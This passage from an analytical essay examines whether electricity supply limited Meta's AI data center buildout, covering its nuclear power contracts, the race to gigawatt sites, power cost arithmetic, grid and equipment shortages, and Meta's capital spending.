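Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, argues that existing plants might not have stayed open, and that supporting them has just as much impact as finding new sources. Clinton was due to close in 2017 after years of losses. Illinois saved it with a subsidy, paid for by electricity customers, that runs out in mid-2027, when Meta's contract begins. Constellation cites an estimate by the consultancy Brattle Group that closing the plant would add more than 34 million metric tons of carbon emissions over 20 years. This is a good argument in Clinton's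 case, although it depends on the plant still losing money in today's market, with demand for electricity rising.

The argument that Meta's contract kept plants open is weaker for the Ohio plants, because it's hard to see why Vistra would have closed them in the 2020s. Vistra says they were on a path to retirement as recently as 2020, but in 2024 it bought their owner for $3.4 billion. Nuclear News' *The Meta-Vistra deal* (2026) reports that Perry received a 20-year license extension in July 2025, six months before the contract. The price PJM pays for capacity had also jumped almost tenfold in the auction for 2025–26, then hit the legal maximum of about $329 per megawatt per day in the next two. At that price, 2,176 MW of capacity would earn up to $260 million a year, before any electricity sales.

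Meta's money could matter more in the 2030s. Davis-Besse's license runs out in 2037, about ten years before Meta's contract ends, and one of the two Beaver Valley reactors has a license that runs out in 2036. Vistra says the contracts give it the certainty to seek 20-year license extensions for every reactor. The contracts also make the uprates easier to justify, since an upgrade finished in 2034 would be a poor investment at a reactor that had to shut two years later. High electricity prices might have persuaded Vistra to do some of this work without Meta, but a guaranteed buyer surely helps.

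The contracts will probably add supply, but mostly after 2030 and much less than the headline figure. PJM expects data centers alone to add as much as 30 GW of demand between 2025 and 2030. The 433 MW of uprates would cover about 1.4% of that, and the first of them is due in 2031.

### Where the new reactors stand

By late 2026 neither Oklo nor TerraPower had a working commercial reactor, and both were still building the first of its kind somewhere else.

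Oklo has further to go with regulators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, denied Oklo's first application, for a reactor of only 1.5 MW, in 2022. Oklo has changed the size several times since, and broke ground on a 75 MW version in Idaho in September 2025. As of January 2026, it hoped to start that reactor in late 2027 or early 2028, according to Power Magazine's *Meta Locks In Up to 6.6 GW of Nuclear Power*. The Department of Energy is authorizing the Idaho reactor under a pilot program, which lets Oklo avoid the usual NRC process. Oklo is still preparing an NRC application for commercial sites such as Ohio. The NRC has approved the main design criteria for the Idaho reactor, an early step that should help but is not a license.

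Fuel has been a problem for the whole industry. Both companies' designs need uranium enriched well beyond the level that ordinary reactors use, and the United States has very little capacity to produce it. On 12 November 2026 Oklo (2026) announced contracts with Centrus, an enrichment company whose plant is also in Pike County. The contracts cover enough fuel for up to five reactors for several years, and Meta's advance payment supports the purchase. This is probably the most concrete result of the Oklo deal so far. However, five reactors would produce 375 MW, less than a third of the planned campus's capacity, and some of the fuel is meant for other Oklo projects. Centrus also has to build new enrichment capacity, and deliveries start only in 2029, which leaves little room for delay if the first Ohio reactor is to run in 2030.

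TerraPower is further along. The NRC gave it a construction permit for its first plant, in Kemmerer, Wyoming, in March 2026, and work on the plant itself began in April. TerraPower (2026) expects to finish in 2030, though Power Magazine reports that commercial operation would follow in 2031. The Department of Energy wanted a plant running within seven years when it chose the project in 2020, but TerraPower announced a delay in December 2022 because it couldn't get fuel.

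Then in September 2026 Bechtel, TerraPower's main contractor and its construction partner since 2020, left before the full building phase. Both companies said they would "move forward separately", according to World Nuclear News' *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project* (2026). Bechtel is staying to finish a test facility for the sodium coolant. TerraPower will look for a new contractor and says the schedule hasn't changed, which seems optimistic for a first-of-a-kind plant five months into construction. For later plants, it has an agreement with the South Korean builder Hyundai Engineering & Construction, which would build up to eight reactors with guarantees on price and completion.

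Kemmerer, which isn't one of Meta's reactors, gives a rough idea of how long Meta's might take. The NRC accepted its permit application in March 2024, so even if TerraPower finishes on time in 2030, it will have taken about six years from then. In January 2026 TerraPower and Meta planned to choose a site for their first two units "in the coming months", and they don't appear to have announced one since. If they applied for a permit in early 2027 and kept to the same pace, the units would be ready in 2033. A second review of the same design should go faster, so 2032 is still possible, but the companies have little time left for delays.

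It is also unclear who would pay for a long delay. Eric Chung of the consultancy West Monroe told Power Magazine that Meta seems to be taking on the cost and schedule risk for Oklo and TerraPower, though the terms aren't public. He worries that very large overruns could lead the companies to ask state legislatures for help. Electricity customers in New Hampshire and Connecticut already subsidize nuclear plants under state laws.

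## Was energy the constraint that held Meta back?

Zuckerberg's forecast about gigawatt sites was right. Apparently no company had a 1 GW data center in 2025, and at least two had one by the end of 2026, but neither was Meta.

### Who reached a gigawatt first?

It was probably Amazon, at a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that the AI company Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) reports that five more buildings were running there by 23 March 2026, which brought the computing equipment to 910 MW. Epoch AI usually adds 20% at Amazon's sites for cooling and other loads, which brings the total to about 1.1 GW. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave that figure for the site in May. The computing equipment alone passed 1 GW in about October.

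These dates are uncertain because Epoch AI infers most of them from the state of a building's roof and generators. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives an error of a factor of 1.4 either way for 80% of estimates, so 910 MW could easily be 650 or 1,270 MW. If the true figure is at the low end, the first gigawatt site may have been Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but the year would still be 2026. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the site's computing equipment at 946 MW in mid-June.

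Capacity is also different from use. Epoch AI says that data centers typically average 60–80% of their capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. Applying that range to its late November estimates gives:

| Site | Computing equipment | Whole site, with cooling | Likely average use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 MW | about 1,740 MW | 1,050–1,400 MW |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 MW | about 1,240 MW | 750–1,000 MW |
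| Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | about 1,150 MW | 690–920 MW |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 MW | about 740–810 MW | 450–650 MW |

The last two columns are rough because they rely on standard allowances for cooling. Only Colossus 2 is likely to pass the strictest test, which is average use above 1 GW.

Measured AI says Prometheus has reached 1 GW, but its figure includes cloud capacity that Meta rents elsewhere in the region. Epoch AI's building-by-building count seems the better guide to the site itself. Epoch AI was also more optimistic in November 2025, when its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Prometheus would pass 1 GW in May 2026.

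The forecast's timing was right, but the "many years of lead time" behind it look too pessimistic. Amazon began clearing land at New Carlisle two months before Zuckerberg's interview and reached a gigawatt about 25 months later. SpaceXAI started from an existing building and reached 946 MW of computing in less than 16 months. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, the 150 MW that Zuckerberg called big in April 2024 would reach 1 GW in July 2026, so the largest sites have grown roughly in line with a steady trend.

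### Finished tents, no turbines

The best evidence that energy held Meta back comes from Prometheus. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) describes a row of tents that looked structurally complete in May 2026 but weren't running, while crews were still working on the Socrates South gas plant next door. On 31 August, infrared drone video showed heat coming from four of the six tents there, and about 69% of the plant's rated capacity in operation. Twelve more tents to the north looked finished but had no power. Socrates North was meant to supply half of them, but a drone survey earlier in August found no turbines running there, only three small diesel generators.

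Based on project documents, Epoch AI expected both plants to be fully running by 30 November. That would raise the capacity of the site's computing equipment by 44%, from 471 to 676 MW. So power was probably the binding constraint on a large share of Prometheus for at least part of 2026.

The other six northern tents may not get power until much later, because they depend on a third gas plant, Socrates the Younger, which should produce up to 250 MW and is due by the third quarter of 2028. Before then, Prometheus will grow mainly through three leased buildings that the developer Vantage is still constructing. Of the 346 MW of computing still to come, 192 MW depends on those buildings and 154 MW on the gas plant.

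Drone images don't show whether a tent is full of chips, though. Meta knew when its power plants were due and could have sent the chips somewhere else in the meantime. Tents are also cheap compared with the equipment that goes in them, so finishing them early costs little. The idle tents are good evidence that power arrived last at this site, but they don't prove that Meta had unused GPUs.

Energy apparently did hold other companies back. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company was short of power rather than GPUs, according to a Chinese analysis translated by the newsletter ruima (2025). CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* likewise describes companies that lacked enough power for chips they already had, and waits of up to seven years for power in Northern Virginia. The Information reported that the Texas grid could supply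 only eight of a possible 20 buildings at Abilene until it had new transmission lines.

Rob Gramlich, a grid consultant, told Fortune (2026) that the US electricity industry had "got out of practice" after about 25 years of little growth in demand. Equipment is also in short supply. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* says that transformers used to arrive in 24 to 30 months and now take four or five years. It also says that nearly half of the 12 GW of US data center capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation, and that AEP Ohio, the utility in the New Albany area, paused all new data center connections. That pause would help explain why Meta built its own plants there.

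### What does it cost to pay double for electricity?

The main argument against energy as a hard limit is that electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. A company that has already paid for the chips can afford to pay far more than the usual price for power if doing so gets the power sooner.

Epoch AI's data center hub puts the capital cost of 1 GW of servers at $44 billion: $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including the building and its cooling. Suppose the hardware lasts five years and the rest 15. Suppose also that the site runs at full capacity all year, uses 20% extra for cooling, and pays $80 per megawatt-hour, a plausible price for a large industrial customer. The electricity then comes to:

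1 GW × 1.2 × 8,760 hours × $80 per MWh ≈ $0.84 billion a year

| Yearly cost of 1 GW of servers | Normal price | Doubled price |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | $6.00 billion | $6.00 billion |
| Building, cooling and other costs | $0.93 billion | $0.93 billion |
| Electricity | $0.84 billion | $1.68 billion |
| Total | $7.77 billion | $8.61 billion |

Doubling the price of electricity to $160 per megawatt-hour, about what the average American household pays, raises the total by only 11%. The table leaves out staff, repairs and the cost of borrowing, and including them would make electricity's share even smaller. Epoch AI's recent estimates for individual sites imply a slightly lower capital cost, about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, but that barely changes the result.

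Waiting for power is expensive by comparison. A finished gigawatt site with no power wastes about $580 million a month in hardware and buildings. If Meta paid double for electricity over the full five-year life of the chips, the extra $4.2 billion would equal the cost of about seven months of waiting. If it needed expensive on-site power for only two years, until a grid connection arrived, the extra cost would equal less than three months of waiting. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* also concludes that paying twice as much to get power sooner may be worth it, because power generation is about 7% of a data center's cost.

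This is a strong argument about what Meta should be willing to pay for power, but it is weaker evidence of whether anyone can deliver it at that price.

### Can everyone buy their way out?

*Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, a December 2025 newsletter by four Epoch AI researchers, argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a later Epoch AI overview, Ostrovsky (2026) argues that operators who can pay for chips can probably pay for power too. Ostrovsky's example is xAI, now SpaceXAI, which used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days.

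Ostrovsky also mentions flexible demand. Grids are built for the few hours a year when demand peaks, and have capacity to spare the rest of the time. If data centers cut their annual use by 0.25%, or about 22 hours of full use, and made all the cuts at those peaks, that could free up 76 GW on US grids. Training could probably tolerate this better than most kinds of computing, but as Ostrovsky notes, data centers would already be doing it if it were easy.

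The best opposing case is Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), which wasn't written as a reply to Epoch AI. It agrees that the United States has enough electricity and argues that the trouble is connecting to it. The median new power plant waited less than 20 months for a grid connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Operators study requests in the order they arrive, so a valuable project can spend years behind speculative ones, and when an earlier project drops out, they may have to redo the studies for those behind it. Texas had requests from 143.5 GW of data centers in October 2025, when its record demand from all customers was 85.9 GW. (Many of these will never exist. Developers often ask for the same project in several places, and 72% of US connection requests since 2000 ended in withdrawal.)

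The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because Ostrovsky also calls grid connections a bottleneck. They differ mostly over how far on-site gas can replace the grid. Works in Progress considers on-site gas a temporary fix, since grid power is more reliable and on average cheaper. The price matters little to Meta, as the cost table shows, but the supply of turbines matters more. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* says that large gas turbines take two to four years to arrive and that manufacturers' order books often run to 2028–2030. One rich buyer can pay for earlier delivery, but the whole industry can't, because each turbine delivered early to one buyer delays another's.

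In *The real bottleneck*, fullmetalresearcher recalls that Musk had predicted much the same sequence as Zuckerberg, from chips to transformers to power generation. SpaceXAI then got around the power problem at Colossus 2 by putting its turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly for faster approval. Meta got around it in Ohio by using smaller machines. Epoch AI's view fits these projects well, which are a few hundred megawatts to a gigawatt each. Works in Progress seems closer to the truth for the 5 GW Hyperion, where Meta is paying for both large gas plants and long transmission lines but still can't get either quickly.

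### Chips and memory

The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, as reported by Asianet Newsable, attributes the limits on data center growth to late grid connections and scarce power equipment, but also to shortages of memory and advanced chip packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, has sold all its capacity for this kind of packaging through 2026, according to the podcast SuperDataScience, and Nvidia has reportedly taken about 60% of it through 2027. A new chip factory takes two to three years to build, longer than SpaceXAI needed for Colossus 2. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told the Dwarkesh Podcast that scaling power in the United States "will not be a problem". He expects a severe memory shortage first, and thinks that by 2030 the main limit on AI computing will be ASML, the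 Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips.

Patel also said that an H100 is worth more today than it was three years ago. Older chips do less work per watt, so if power were the only thing in short supply, operators would replace their H100s with newer chips and the old ones would lose value. Rising prices suggest that newer chips are also hard to get. They don't rule out a power shortage, because an H100 that is already installed has power.

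Demand keeps all of these shortages going. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Buyers therefore want more of every input, and different inputs can run out in different places. A company might lack power for its chips in Virginia and, in the same month, lack enough memory to use the power it has in Texas.

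Public opposition is harder to separate from energy. Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists public opposition, grid capacity and permitting rules among the tightening US constraints. In Louisiana, the landowners and consumer groups are fighting Entergy's lines and gas plants more than Meta's buildings, so if they win, the effect on Meta will be a shortage of power.

### Has Meta run short of money?

Zuckerberg expected energy to run out before capital did. Bloomberg Government's *Meta's 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025) reported that Meta's shares plunged in October 2025 after he warned of higher spending. He told analysts, "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting." In January 2026 he set up Meta Compute, an initiative to plan for scarce chips and energy together. Quartz (2026) quotes his plan to build "tens of gigawatts this decade". The same month, Hsiao's *Earnings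 call summary* described AI capacity as a strategic bottleneck for Meta and said its long-term plans centered on chips, energy and efficiency. If Meta had been sure that energy was its one real limit, it would probably have planned more narrowly.

In July, Meta expected capital expenditure of $130–145 billion for 2026 and declined to give a figure for 2027, according to Dolphin Research's *META (Minutes* (2026). That is more than half of Meta's annual revenue at its recent pace. At $44 billion per gigawatt, it would pay for about 3 GW of servers and their buildings. Prometheus added only about 0.6 GW of computing between October 2025 and November 2026. The comparison is loose because Meta also has other sites to pay for and orders chips well ahead, but its budget was clearly large enough for Prometheus to reach a gigawatt.

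Meta's finances do show strain, though. Meta (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $64.6 billion, up 26% from a year earlier, but costs rose 68% to $51.6 billion and the operating margin fell from 40% to 20%. Electricity accounts for almost none of the $20.9 billion increase in quarterly costs. At the price used above, running all 676 MW of Prometheus at full power would cost about $130 million a quarter.

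So far, energy seems to have constrained Meta before capital, roughly as Zuckerberg predicted. Meta had trouble finding power in Ohio while it was still increasing its spending. Capital may soon become a constraint too. The four largest cloud companies, including Meta, spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025, and Quartz cites projections of $600–700 billion for 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts worldwide AI capital spending at nearly $1 trillion a year and argues that a faster buildout would need dramatic economic changes. Meta can't keep doubling its spending for long if its costs grow more than twice as fast as its revenue.

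### Does power explain Meta's place in AI?

Llama 4 got a weak reception in April 2025. Eighteen months later, Meta called Muse Wonder its "first frontier model". An obvious possible explanation is that Meta fell behind because it lacked power and caught up when Prometheus came online.

The first half of that story is weak. Meta had the roughly 140 MW that its Llama 4 cluster needed, and the cluster was one of the larger ones of its time, so it's hard to blame a power shortage for the disappointing model. CSIS points to the sudden efficiency gains of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and better methods could have improved Llama 4 too without more power. More power might also have helped.

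The second half is more plausible. Meta trained Muse Wonder on Prometheus and would have struggled to do that on the older cluster. But it also reorganized its AI work and hired many new researchers in 2025, so staff and methods changed between the two models, as well as computing power. Meta finished the model while some of its tents still needed turbines. The shortage may have made Muse Wonder smaller or delayed it, but it didn't stop Meta from building a model it considers competitive.

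Other companies' experience also suggests that a lab's own trouble with the grid need not decide how good its models are, because it can rent computing that someone else has already powered, as Meta did when it leased buildings in Ohio. SpaceXAI owns the largest site in Epoch AI's data and shares it with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Anthropic uses the only two sites in that data with more than 1 GW of computing equipment, and owns neither. Training a model with the Muse methods on a cluster the size of Llama 4's, then comparing it with Muse, would directly test how much Prometheus mattered.
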